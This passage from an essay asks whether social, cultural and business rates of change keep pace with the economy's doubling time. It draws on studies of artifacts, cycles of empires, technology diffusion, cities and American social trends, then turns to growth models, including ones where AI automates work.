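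Records of religions favor the survivors. Islam is about 1,400 years old and Christianity about 2,000, but a small sect that breaks up after ten years may leave no trace. Leaving out such sects makes religions look longer-lived than they are, whereas companies look too short-lived when the surviving ones are left out. The median lifespan of a religion could be a few decades or many centuries.

Even with perfect records, the share of processes near the doubling time would depend on what someone chose to count as a process. Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley (2021), in *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?*, argue that social indicators have no common unit, so nobody can add the divorce rate to life expectancy to get the speed of society. They also doubt that anyone could compile a sensible list of social innovations. One attempt from 1933 included basketball, the passport,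 Esperanto and the Ku Klux Klan.

### Rates fall as the measuring interval lengthens

Things also seem to change faster when we measure them over shorter intervals. The paleontologist Philip Gingerich showed this for animal evolution in the 1980s, and Perreault found the same for human artifacts.

He compared 573 rates of change in artifacts with 503 in animals, each based on a single dimension, such as the width of a spear point, at two dates. Taking logarithms turns the change into a rate:

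rate = |ln(x₂/x₁)| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the two dates, and Δt is the time between them. The formula counts shrinking as much as growing.

If spear points grew steadily, their measured rate of growth would be the same over any interval. In Perreault's data, the rate fell as the interval Δt lengthened, roughly in proportion to Δt^(−0.6). The next table shows the size of this effect. The row for a century comes from his fitted line, and the last column gives the doubling time that the change in size would imply.

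| Interval | Typical change in artifacts | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 9 years |
| A year | 2.2% | 32 years |
| A century | 15% | 500 years |
| A thousand years | 42% | 2,000 years |

How fast pots appear to change depends on the interval between measurements. Measurements a year apart give a doubling time well within a factor of three of the economy's, while measurements a thousand years apart make pots look almost static. Both results are correct. The figure of 5,600 years is the interval over which the fitted change reaches a doubling.

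Perreault gives two main reasons for the pattern. First, changes in opposite directions cancel out over a long interval, so a pot that gets wider for a century and narrower for the next shows no net change. Second, many things can change only so far. A spear point as long as an arm, for example, would be useless. When the total change is limited, dividing it by a longer interval gives a lower rate.

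The exponent helps to show how much each contributes. If sizes followed a steady trend, the measured rate would not fall as the interval Δt lengthened. If sizes wandered at random, typical net change would grow with the square root of time, and the rate would fall as Δt^(−0.5). If sizes had already reached their limits, the rate would fall as Δt^(−1). The exponent for artifacts is −0.6, so on average their net change grows slightly more slowly with time than it would in a random walk.

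This problem is much smaller for things that keep growing or shrinking. The number of publications doubled every 17.3 years over more than three centuries and every 14.0 years in recent decades. The price of solar panels halved every five years from 1956 to 2013, and has fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, which means halving every six or seven years. But much cultural change is impossible to place because it wanders up and down, and so has no meaningful doubling time.

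Estimates of company lifespans have a related problem, because a 60-year record can't cover the whole life of a company that lasts 80 years. When Daepp and colleagues looked only at companies that appeared and disappeared between 1975 and 2009, the fitted curve implied a half-life of 5.3 years. Extending the record back to 1950 raised it to 7.1 years, still below the ten or more they got when they included the survivors.

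Assuming a constant yearly risk may also understate how long the oldest companies last. Out of 100 million companies, a risk of about 10 percent would leave roughly 4,500 after a century and none after two. Yet the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in AD 578, lasted until 2006. A few very old companies hardly affect the half-life, but they could raise the average lifespan considerably.

### Does modern culture move quickly?

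Rates of change in archaeological pots may not hold for modern culture. *The pace of modern culture* (2020), by Ben Lambert of Imperial College London and colleagues, measured modern cultural change using methods that biologists had developed for animals. According to Inside Science, the study tracked the musical content of songs on the Billboard Hot 100 from 1960 to 2010, the topics of American, Irish and English novels from 1840 to 1890 and of British Medical Journal articles from 1960 to 2008, and the size of cars sold in the United States from 1950 to 2010. It compared these with about a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches.

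Lambert's team found that modern culture generally evolves no faster than the animals they compared it with. Scientific American explains that biologists had chosen to study these animals in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades, and that they probably evolve about as fast as animals can, so the result doesn't mean that culture evolves very slowly. It also conflicts less than it seems to with Perreault's finding that culture changes faster than biology, because his difference was large only over long intervals. His artifacts changed by 2.2 percent over a single year and his animals by about 1.5 percent, compared with 42 percent and 6 percent over a thousand years.

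About a quarter of the cultural traits that Lambert's team studied kept returning to an average, according to ZME Science. The researchers attribute the lack of long-term change to forces that hold culture in place, Cosmos reports. They suspect that much of this stability comes from people's tastes, because listeners and readers favor songs and books near an optimum that shifts over time.

Whether other rates of change cluster near the economy's doubling time depends partly on what we count, because an item and the kind of item it belongs to can change at very different speeds. A hit song may leave the charts within weeks, while the style of music on the charts stays much the same for years. Clothing probably shows the same split, since designs change every season but people have worn trousers for centuries. If we count songs, culture changes much faster than the economy, but some parts of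 musical style have no long-term rate of change.

### How strong is the present-day pattern?

Regional differences give little support to the idea that economic growth sets the pace for constitutions. If it did, constitutions would be shorter-lived where economies grow faster. Elkins and colleagues found average lifespans of about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in Western Europe. But African and Latin American economies have not grown three times as fast as Western Europe's, and Asia, with the fastest growth of recent decades, is in the middle. In their data, crises such as war or a change of regime did endanger constitutions. Constitutions may last about as long as the economy takes to double because political crises happen to occur about that often.

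There is better evidence that some social rates keep the same order from place to place. Currie and Mace (2014), in *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, studied features of social organization in sub-Saharan Africa and in the islands of Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Features that changed quickly in one region tended to change quickly in the other, even though the societies had separate histories. So how fast a custom changes may depend partly on what kind of custom it is. This gives some support to the idea of stable ratios between social processes, but it doesn't tie any of them to economic growth.

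Quite a few of the things that economists and political scientists count, including companies, publications and constitutions, have characteristic times of ten to twenty years, so they change at one to two times the pace of the economy. This is weak evidence of a link to economic growth, because researchers with sixty years of records would find about as many such processes even if none of them had anything to do with growth.

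## Did the rest of society speed up when the economy did?

Historical changes are a better test of whether economic growth drives other rates in society than a survey of present-day rates, which cannot show this. The economy's doubling time fell sharply with farming and again with industry, so anything closely tied to growth should have sped up greatly too.

### A cycle for every growth mode

Hanson made the most sweeping claim of this kind in *The Great Cycle Rule*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Accounts of each growth mode tend to focus on one cycle: ice ages for foragers, the rise and fall of empires for farmers, and the business cycle for industry. Hanson noticed that each cycle lasts about a quarter to a third of its mode's doubling time, so the economy grows by 20 to 30 percent during one cycle. He wrote that he had "no idea why" this pattern holds.

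| Mode | Main cycle | Length | Doubling time | Ratio | Growth in one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Ice ages | 100,000 years | 250,000 years | 0.40 | 32% |
| Farming | Empires | 200–300 years | 1,000 years | 0.20–0.30 | 15–23% |
| Industry | Business cycle | 5 years | 15 years | 0.33 | 26% |

The ratios vary a little more than Hanson's summary suggests, but they are still within a factor of two of each other, while the doubling times differ by a factor of almost 17,000. With today's doubling time of 21 years, the ratio for the business cycle is 0.24, which is consistent with the others.

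Ice ages should not count as support, though. They follow slow changes in the Earth's orbit, so their timing would have been the same even if foragers had multiplied ten times faster. They also came about every 41,000 years until roughly a million years ago, which would make the ratio 0.16 for the first half of the foraging era. Without ice ages, only two cycles remain, which is weak evidence of a pattern.

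Hanson also chose the cycles when he already knew the doubling times, and each era offers several. Some historians of farming societies describe waves of political violence every 40 to 60 years, with a ratio of about 0.05. In 1925 the economist Nikolai Kondratieff proposed fifty-year waves in industrial growth, with a ratio of 3.3. To see how much this freedom matters, suppose that the ratios for well-known cycles are scattered evenly on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range. The chance that one picked at random falls within a factor of two of the ice-age ratio is

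log 4 / log 100 = 0.30

The chance that one farming cycle and one industrial cycle both match is 9 percent. With three cycles to choose from in each era, the chance of finding a match in both eras is 43 percent.

Hanson used the rule to forecast that a new mode that doubled the economy every month would have a main cycle of about a week. He repeated the forecast in *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, on Overcoming Bias, for an economy of ems, his word for computer emulations of particular human brains. In the same post he described a second pattern, in the timing of inventions such as writing and the computer. He called it a weak inference from only three data points, which is equally true of the cycle rule.

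### Do empires rise and fall every three centuries?

The farming row of the table depends on Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models. In *Secular Cycles*, Turchin and Sergey Nefedov argue that farming states went through cycles of about three hundred years. For roughly a century after a disaster, land is plentiful and the population grows. Over the next fifty years or so, land runs short, wages fall, and there are more nobles than good positions for them. Then famine, plague and civil war break the state, and fighting among the surviving nobles can keep the population down for another century or more.

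The blogger Scott Alexander checked Turchin and Nefedov's argument in *Book Review* and was mostly persuaded. Their book presents eight case studies from England, France, Rome and Russia, with long series of prices, wages, rents and buried coins. Lead pollution from Roman industry, preserved in Greenland's ice, rises and falls four times, once for each Roman cycle in the book.

Alexander worries that the theory leaves too much room to choose evidence and adjust the cycles. The book uses different statistics for different countries, and several other Roman indicators he found online did not show the four peaks. He could fit Chinese history to the theory only by using cycles of 240, 241 and 324 years and grouping dynasties in convenient ways. The theory also allows invasions or changes in climate to lengthen or shorten a cycle, which makes it hard to refute.

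Turchin replied in *Why Theory Is Important* that the theory determines which variables matter, so he had not searched through thousands of series for ones that fit. He also pointed to the United States, where he had tested predictions that he and Nefedov had derived from other countries.

Even if the cycles are real, their length does not seem to depend on the economy's long-run doubling time. Turchin and Nefedov accept that cycles in North Africa lasted only about a hundred years. They attribute this to polygamy, which let successful leaders father many more sons, so the nobility grew faster. Nothing suggests that North African economies were growing three times as fast as Europe's. In the Roman Empire, population rose from about 40 million to 65 million in the 190 years before the plague of AD 165, a doubling time of about 270 years. Growth during the recovery part of a cycle, which is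 when the land gets used up, was therefore nearly four times as fast as the long-run average for farming economies.

The American case is a more direct problem for the cycle rule. Turchin counts one and a half cycles in the United States between 1780 and 2010, or about 150 years per cycle. If these are cycles of the same kind, then by the industrial era they had become half as long as earlier ones, while the world economy's doubling time had fallen almost fiftyfold.

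### New technologies reach other countries sooner

Historians can measure the spread of technology much better than the fall of empires. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and reports that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, including solar panels, electric cars and mobile networks.

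Records of the first use of a technology are often missing, so these researchers infer the date from the way its use grew afterwards. Simplified, the equation is

ln y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the amount of the technology in use in year t, τ is the year of its invention, and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country where use is still climbing steeply must have started late. The method fails when the data are too noisy to show the curve, and Fink and colleagues kept only the 57 percent of estimates that were plausible and precise.

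Lags averaged 41 years and ranged from 117 years for spinning machinery to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. They were about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so they halved roughly every 62 years. In advanced economies, where lags were shorter to begin with, they halved about once a century.

The next table shows whether adoption sped up as much as the economy did. It lists the world economy's doubling time around the date of each invention, divided by the invention's adoption lag. The doubling times come from De Long's series without his adjustment for new goods, except the one for 4G, which is today's 21 years.

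| Technology | Invention | Average lag | Economy's doubling time | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 years | 101 years | 0.9 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 101 years | 1.3 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 45 years | 0.9 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 45 years | 1.2 |
| Synthetic fiber | 1924 | 37 years | 36 years | 1.0 |
| Solar panels | 1954 | 56 years | 15 years | 0.3 |
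| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 years | 14 years | 1.1 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 19 years | 1.4 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 19 years | 0.5 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 22 years | 3.7 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 years | 21 years | 10 |

For two centuries, the spread of new technologies sped up closely in line with the economy. A new technology took about one doubling of the world economy to reach the average country, which meant a century in the 1780s and fifteen to twenty years in the 1970s. Of the 27 technologies from before 1980, all but solar panels and electric cars have a relative rate between 0.7 and 2.0.

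Some of this closeness is luck. Using the doubling time at the date of invention is a rough choice, because the economy was speeding up during the older technologies' long adoption lags. The measured lags also depend on which records are available. For tractors, the median lag and the 90th and 99th percentiles are all 69 years, which puts adoption in 1961 in most countries, probably because the data begin then. The two series also share only one acceleration, so anything that shrank from about a century to about fifteen years over the same period would have passed this test.

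The ratio has climbed since 1980. The lags of recent inventions look short partly because data that end in 2023 cannot include a country that adopts 4G in 2030. But the change is probably real for digital technologies. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. It could spread over the existing internet. Clean energy, by contrast, has typically needed decades to win even one percent of its market.

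A technology can also arrive early without many people using it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a technology about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, this gap was wider for newer ones. So as the economy sped up, the time until first use shortened much more than the time until most people benefited.

### How much of the economy changes in a generation

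In a draft essay for a course, De Long, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, estimates how quickly whole sectors change. Since 1870, he writes, about a fifth of the world economy has become five times as productive every thirty years, while the other four-fifths has improved by about 25 percent. Average productivity therefore doubles:

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2

A different fifth of the economy leads in each generation, from steam power to mass production to information technology. In the century before 1870, productivity in the leading sectors of Britain, its near neighbors and parts of North America rose fivefold, doubling about every 43 years. Since 1870, productivity in leading sectors has doubled about every 13 years.

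That is slightly more than a threefold speed-up, compared with about fivefold for world output between 1750–1850 and today. The two figures are similar, but this is weak evidence that society kept pace with growth, because growth consists largely of rising productivity in leading sectors. The estimate is more useful for showing who has to adjust. De Long thinks most people see moderate change at work and a complete change in about a fifth of what they consume. Workers in the leading sectors find that little is the same after thirty years, and those who keep doing their job the old way may earn only a quarter of what they expected.

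### Larger cities and faster walking

People in large cities earn more, invent more and walk faster. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, described such differences with a power law:

Y = c·P^β

Y is a total for the city, such as all wages or all new patents, P is its population, and c is a constant. If β is 1, a city twice as large has twice the total. If β is above 1, the amount per person rises with size too. For total wages in 363 American metropolitan areas in 2006, β was 1.13. Doubling the population then multiplies total wages by

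2^1.13 = 2.19

and wages per person by 2.19 / 2 = 1.09, an increase of about 9 percent. Bettencourt and colleagues put β at 1.27 for new patents, so patents per person rise by about 21 percent. Walking speed is not a total, so its exponent applies directly. They estimated it at 0.09, which means that people in a city twice the size walk about 6 percent faster.

A city with ten times the population of another tends to have 35 percent higher wages per person, 86 percent more patents per person and 23 percent faster walking. If the same pattern holds beyond cities, richer and more inventive places are also faster in other ways, but not proportionally.

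But *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) shows that a comparison between cities need not describe how any of them changes over time. Across the 19 cities in one dataset, land area rises with population to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so larger cities are denser. Within individual cities, though, area grew roughly in proportion to population, which means the larger cities had been denser all along. For American wages between 1969 and 2015, the exponent across cities hardly changed, while the average exponent within a city was between 4 and 5, probably because wages rose everywhere, even where population barely grew.

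Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* describes work on traffic delays in 101 American cities that found no link between how delays scale across cities and how they scale within a city over time. It also describes a study of 32 Chinese cities in which power laws described both kinds of scaling well.

City size is also a poor measure of economic growth. A city with 9 percent higher wages is richer, but its economy doesn't necessarily double sooner. The comparison suggests that pace may depend on how rich or crowded a place is, not that it depends on how fast the economy grows.

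*Shifting Patterns of Social Interaction* used computer vision to compare footage of four public spaces in New York, Boston and Philadelphia from 1979–80 with footage from 2008–10. Average walking speed rose by 15 percent between the two periods, a rate at which it would take about 150 years to double. The time people spent lingering halved, and MIT News' *Pedestrians now walk faster and linger less, researchers find* reports a 14 percent fall in the number who lingered at all. The world economy nearly tripled over the same period, but its growth rate barely changed, so faster growth can't explain the faster walking. Higher incomes might, if people whose time is worth more are less willing to waste it.

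### Output left population behind

The ratio between population and output is the clearest example of a ratio that changed. In farming societies, the two grew at almost the same rate, because better harvests mostly fed more people.

With industry, output pulled far ahead. The rate of doubling of output per person is the difference between the other two rates. If output doubles every T_Y years and population every T_P years, output per person doubles every

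1 / (1/T_Y − 1/T_P)

years. The recent figures below use the world's population growth rate in 2020.

| | Doubling time, AD 1–1500 | Recent doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,130 years | 66 years | 17-fold |
| Output | 900 years | 21 years | 43-fold |
| Output per person | 4,400 years | 31 years | about 140-fold |

Population growth sped up a great deal in calendar time, but by less than half as much as output growth, so its rate relative to output growth fell from 0.8 to 0.3. WIPO estimates that income per person has risen more than tenfold since the Industrial Revolution.

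The figure of 4,400 years is very uncertain, because it comes from a small difference between two rough estimates that are not independent. But the split itself is clear, because if incomes had doubled every 31 years since AD 1, people in 1500 would have been hundreds of trillions of times richer than their ancestors in AD 1.

This ratio matters more than most because it changed how people live. In a farming society that grew faster only by adding people, each family might have lived much as its grandparents did. Someone in the year 1000 who expected the ratio to stay the same through the next great acceleration would have predicted a vast population of poor farmers and missed the rise in living standards.

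### Has American life been speeding up?

Since at least 1970, when Alvin Toffler published *Future Shock*, popular books have claimed that society keeps speeding up. Kavanagh and colleagues tested the idea with American data, mostly from 1900 to 2020. They sorted their indicators into seven groups: population, health, home and leisure, religion, work, wealth, and law and order. To help decide which changes matter most to people, they consulted a psychologists' scale that ranks events such as bereavement, divorce and dismissal by how stressful they are.

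They concluded that American society changed less between 1970 and 2020 than in the fifty years before. The table shows some of their evidence, with two exceptions in the last rows.

| Indicator | Earlier change | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of mothers in childbirth | Halved every 5.4 years, 1935–1956 | Halved every 17 years, 1956–1998 |
| Average household | From 4.99 people in 1880 to 2.76 in 1980 | 2.63 people in 2018 |
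| Women's share of the labor force | From 30% in 1950 to 45% in 1990 | Marginal increase since |
| Students in Muncie, Indiana, who called Christianity the one true religion | From 94% in 1924 to 41% in 1977 | 42% in 1999 |
| Acceptance of sex between adults of the same sex | Low teens until about 1993 | 44% in 2012 |
| People with no religion | 2% in 1948 | 21% in 2019 |

The mix of occupations has also changed slowly in recent years, at less than half the pace of the 1900s and the 1940s, the decades when it changed fastest. Americans have moved between regions less often since about 1980, and the rates at which employers create and destroy jobs have fallen.

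Some of the indicators measure turbulence more than lasting change. Yearly population growth varied more than three times as much in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second, and the suicide rate varied 2.3 times as much. Two world wars and a depression can cause large swings in such figures and still leave them close to where they began. Other changes, such as the declines in maternal deaths and household size, could not have continued for long at the old pace, because few mothers now die in childbirth and a household can't have fewer than one member. The indicators also have no common unit, so the overall verdict is a matter of judgment.

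The series are still a strong argument against a general acceleration, because most of them became steadier and they cover deaths, births, jobs, homes and beliefs, which are a large part of what people mean by social change.

The Economist found much the same in business in December 2015, when it compared executives' talk of ever-increasing speed with American data. Firms less than a year old made up about 8 percent of all firms, down from 13 percent three decades earlier. Workers were staying in their jobs longer than in the 1990s. The typical serving chief executive had been in office for five years, up from three in 2007. Companies were issuing bonds with much longer maturities than in the 1990s, when the average was ten years, and were dropping out of the S&P 500 at about the fifty-year average rate.

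High profits also lasted. About half the companies in the index had earned a pre-tax return of at least 12 percent on their capital in each of the previous five years, the same share as in 2000. A few things had sped up. Patent registrations were growing by 11 percent a year, compared with a long-run 6 percent, and technologies were crossing borders sooner. The Economist suggests that managers mistake a flood of information for a faster world. A chief executive who receives 200 to 400 emails a day sees far more of what happens in the company, even if it happens no faster.

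Neither study tests whether social change sped up with the industrial revolution, because the records start too late. When sociologists first studied Muncie in the 1920s, they found that the way people earned a living had changed most since 1885 and religion least. That fits an uneven speed-up during rapid industrialization, but the evidence covers only one town over forty years.

### Did social change slow down when growth did?

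Economic growth has slowed since the 1960s. Kavanagh and colleagues cite the economist Robert Gordon's finding that American productivity growth peaked between 1928 and 1950 and has been slow since 1972. If social change follows growth, it should have slowed too, and much of it did, so a calmer society is consistent with a link between the two.

World economic growth is now about a third slower than in the 1960s, so any process that kept pace with it should also have slowed by about a third.

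| Process | What happened | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Doubling time rose from 14 to 21 years | One-third slower |
| New firms in the US | Fell from 13% to 8% of all firms | 38% slower |
| US mix of occupations | Changes less than half as fast as in the 1900s and 1940s | More than 50% slower |
| Exits from the S&P 500 | One in twenty each year for fifty years | None |
| Walking speed in three US cities | Rose by 15% in about thirty years | 15% faster |
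| International spread of patented ideas | Time to first foreign citation halved in fifty years | Twice as fast |

The last figure comes from WIPO, which measured the time until a foreign patent cites a new invention. Adoption lags also kept shrinking, and scientific publications have doubled about every 14 years since 1952, with no sign of slowing when the economy did.

Processes that depend on moving information mostly kept accelerating, while those in which people change jobs, move house or start companies mostly slowed down. Attitudes don't fit either group well, since American views on same-sex relationships changed fastest after economic growth had slowed.

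Most of the fall in new firms came after the mid-1980s, when world growth had already slowed and was roughly steady, so its timing doesn't match the slowdown. An aging population could also explain several of these declines, because older people move less, change jobs less and start fewer businesses. Or fewer new firms and less movement between jobs could be holding growth back, rather than the other way around.

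## Why would other rates of change be tied to economic growth?

Past correlations between growth and other rates of change are a poor guide to an economy that doubles in a few years, unless we know what caused them. Economists have several theories that would tie other rates to growth through the capital stock, the replacement of old products, interest rates and the spread of innovations. Each of these links fails under certain conditions.

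### Balanced growth

In the standard growth model, output Y depends on capital K, the number of workers N and the level of technology A:

Y = K^α · (A·N)^(1−α)

Capital means machines, buildings and anything else that people produce in order to make other things. The exponent α is about one-third. People invest a constant share s of output, while a share δ of capital wears out each year, so

growth rate of K = s·Y/K − δ

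If capital grows faster than output, output per unit of capital falls. That leaves less new investment per unit of capital, so capital growth slows. If capital grows more slowly than output, the opposite happens. Both end up growing at the same rate g, the growth rate of technology plus that of the workforce. Consumption is a constant share of output, so it grows at g too. Economists call this balanced growth.

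The ratio of capital to output can still change. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) gives 5 percent a year as the typical wear on capital other than people's skills. At that rate and a saving rate of 25 percent, an economy growing at 3 percent a year settles at a capital stock worth 3.1 years of output (0.25 / (0.03 + 0.05)). At 30 percent growth, it settles at 0.7 years of output. Once the ratio has settled, capital doubles as often as output does.

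The model also gives the speed of recovery after a shock, such as a war that destroys factories. Near balanced growth, the economy closes the gap with its long-run path at a rate of (1 − α)(g + δ). Half of the gap disappears in 13 years at 3 percent growth and in 3 years at 30 percent, so recovery speeds up just over fourfold when growth speeds up tenfold. Recovery speeds up less than growth because the rate of wear, δ, stays at 5 percent. A roof, for example, lasts about the same number of winters however fast the economy grows. If machines also went out of date ten times sooner, raising δ tenfold, recovery would speed up tenfold too.

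In balanced growth, every total that stays a fixed share of output grows at the same rate as output. These totals include investment, total wages and, at constant tax rates, government revenue. The model takes population as given, and it does not link economic growth to lifespans or delays outside the capital stock. For example, police budgets could grow ten times faster without investigations finishing any sooner. Parts of a total can also grow at their own rates. Hanson noted in 1998 that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while the economy took many years to double.

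An input joins the common growth rate if people can make more of it out of saved output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, therefore looked at what happens when AI systems can do the work of people. If wear is small, growth in their model is proportional to s / c^0.7, where c is the cost of an AI that does one person's work. With their figures for the American economy, growth passes 30 percent when

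c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the threshold is about $15,000, their 2023 estimate of the cost of enough hardware to match a human brain. AI workers, machines and output would then double about every two and a half years, but the number of people would not. The growth rate is only slightly lower if investments take a few years to complete.

The common rate also depends on a steady saving share. In Hanson's estimates, which count education and training as investment, the share of capital used to make more capital rose from 7 percent in 1750 to 34 percent in 1995. That would have reduced consumption relative to capital by 29 percent, a small change over 245 years. Because the share can't go above 100 percent, increased saving can't make capital grow faster than consumption forever. An essential input that people can't produce, such as land, is a more lasting problem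 because it can become a bottleneck.

### How long a leading product lasts

Capital can grow without any business closing, but *The Schumpeterian Growth Paradigm* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2015) describes a model that ties growth directly to turnover. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published the model in 1992, building on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new products destroy the market for old ones.

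Workers in the model choose between manufacturing and research. Research succeeds at random, and each success yields a product S times as good as the current leader, which then takes over the market. If challengers overtake the leader L times a year on average, then

growth rate = L · ln S

A leader lasts 1/L years on average, and the economy doubles every ln 2 / (L · ln S) years. Dividing one by the other gives

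average life of a leader / doubling time = ln S / ln 2

L cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the size of each improvement. If each new product is 10 percent better than the last, S is 1.1 and the ratio is 0.14, which means the leader changes about seven times while the economy doubles once.

At 2 percent growth, L is 0.02 / ln 1.1 = 0.21, so a leader lasts 4.8 years and the economy doubles in 35 years. At 24 percent growth, L is 2.5, so a leader lasts 4.8 months and the economy doubles in 2.9 years. Growth is twelve times faster, so what takes a year at 2 percent growth takes a month at 24 percent.

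This result assumes that all the extra growth comes from more frequent steps, but growth of 24 percent could also come from larger ones. If leaders still lasted 4.8 years, each new product would have to be about 3.1 times as good as the last (1.1^12).

| Source of growth | Growth rate | Improvement per step | Average life of a leader | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 10% | 4.8 years | 7.3 |
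| More frequent steps | 24% | 10% | 4.8 months | 7.3 |
| Some of each | 24% | 39% | 1.4 years | 2.1 |
| Larger steps | 24% | 214% | 4.8 years | 0.6 |

So an economy could grow twelve times faster without any change in how often products replace one another. In the full model, larger steps would also raise turnover somewhat, because a bigger reward draws more workers into research. That effect is limited, though, because research can't employ more than the whole workforce.

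There is also a reason to doubt that steps could become twelve times more frequent. An innovator has to recover the cost of research before the next one arrives. If the leader earns a steady yearly profit and the interest rate is r, then

value of being the leader = profit / (r + L)

At an interest rate of 3 percent, a leader earning $1 million a year has a position worth $4.2 million when L is 0.21, but only about $390,000 when L is 2.5. Unless research becomes about ten times cheaper relative to profits, most of it no longer pays. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell illustrates this worry with large language models, where companies keep spending heavily on better models but soon lose the lead to competitors. If he had to choose, though, he thinks a shortage of researchers better explains the limits on growth. If he is right, AI that does research cheaply could make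 the steps much more frequent.

Firms last longer than products because many of them sell more than one. A later version of the model treats a firm as a collection of product lines. At the starting values, a firm with one line that never wins another lasts 4.8 years on average, and a firm with ten lasts 14 years. Multiplying L by twelve would cut those times to 4.8 and 14 months. This calculation leaves out mergers, which end many listed companies.

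American data support the link between turnover and growth within an economy. Aghion and colleagues cite research finding that workers and capital moving as businesses open and close account for about half of productivity growth in manufacturing and 90 percent in retail.

Fast growth doesn't always need such turnover. India's economy is growing about three times as fast as America's, but Aghion and colleagues report that good firms displace bad ones far less there than in America. After thirty years, an American plant is about four times its starting size, while an Indian plant has hardly grown. Owners of Indian textile firms are reluctant to hire managers from outside the family because the courts are too slow to deal with a manager who steals. One of the best predictors of these firms' size is the number of men in the owner's family.

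Turnover can also rise without much growth. Trammell gives the example of a company that spends billions on becoming the leading online shop when customers would have been almost as happy with a rival. The company gains a great deal while adding little to the economy. Weiss (2023), in *Market Concentration, Growth, and Acquisitions*, builds a model in which large firms direct more of their innovation at taking over competitors' markets, so they produce less growth for the same amount of replacement, which means a smaller S in the terms used above. If each step improved quality by only 2 percent, leaders would last about a year in an economy growing at 2 percent.

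### Interest rates and the value of speed

People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, expresses this as

r = d + e·g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, d is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The number e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If e is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

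Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, illustrate the rule by setting d to 1 percent and e to 1. Growth of 1 percent then gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. The table adds two growth rates between these. It also shows the delay that halves the present value of a future payment, 0.693 / r.

| Growth per person | Interest rate | Delay that halves a payment's value | Doubling time of consumption per person |
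|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 35 years | 69 years |
| 2% | 3% | 23 years | 35 years |
| 10% | 11% | 6.3 years | 6.9 years |
| 30% | 31% | 2.2 years | 2.3 years |

At 1 percent growth, half of the interest rate comes from impatience, which growth does not change, but at 30 percent nearly all of it comes from growth. When growth rises fifteenfold, from 2 to 30 percent, the interest rate rises about tenfold. Beyond that, the two rise almost in proportion.

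A promise of $1 million in thirty years is worth about $407,000 today at 3 percent interest and $91 at 31 percent. At the higher rate, few people would build anything that took thirty years to pay off. Finishing a project a year late costs 3 percent of its value at the lower rate and 27 percent at the higher one, so at the higher rate a builder could afford to spend much more on finishing early. When growth speeds up, this gives investors a reason to shorten construction, product development and training, even where no competitor is about to replace them.

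The incentive is weaker for projects whose payoff grows with the economy. A degree that raises someone's pay by a fifth brings in more each year if wages are rising. If that payoff grows at g, its value today shrinks with delay at the rate

r − g = d + (e − 1)·g

When e is 1, this is d, so faster growth does not shorten the horizon. When e is 2, it is d + g, and the horizon shortens a lot. Economists usually set e somewhere between 0.5 and 5, so it is unclear whether faster growth would shorten the horizon. For the same reason, Chow and colleagues say faster growth could raise or lower share prices. Companies would earn more in the future, but investors would discount those earnings more heavily.

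The rule can fail because it assumes that people value extra consumption less as they get richer. They may not if they care only about having more than their neighbors, or if new goods keep appearing. For new goods, Trammell gives the example of the Golden Horde, the Mongol state whose people rode their horses and used their milk and skins. However many horses they had, they might never have been as well off as a middle-class American today. If growth mostly brought more horses, extra consumption would soon lose its value, but if it brings things people have never had, they may want to keep saving for them.

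Risk can also hold interest rates down. Chow and colleagues give a version of the rule for uncertain growth, which becomes, when e is 1,

r = d + g − V/2

where V is the variance of growth. People save more when they fear that growth might go badly for them. It takes a lot of uncertainty to cancel growth of 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 77 percentage points, but other kinds of risk could add to the effect. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which people differ in their circumstances. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe loans in that model falls to near zero even though AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent. Wachter and Wachter expect long-run growth of about 7 percent, with substantial risk, and find that the safe rate rises by only half a point.

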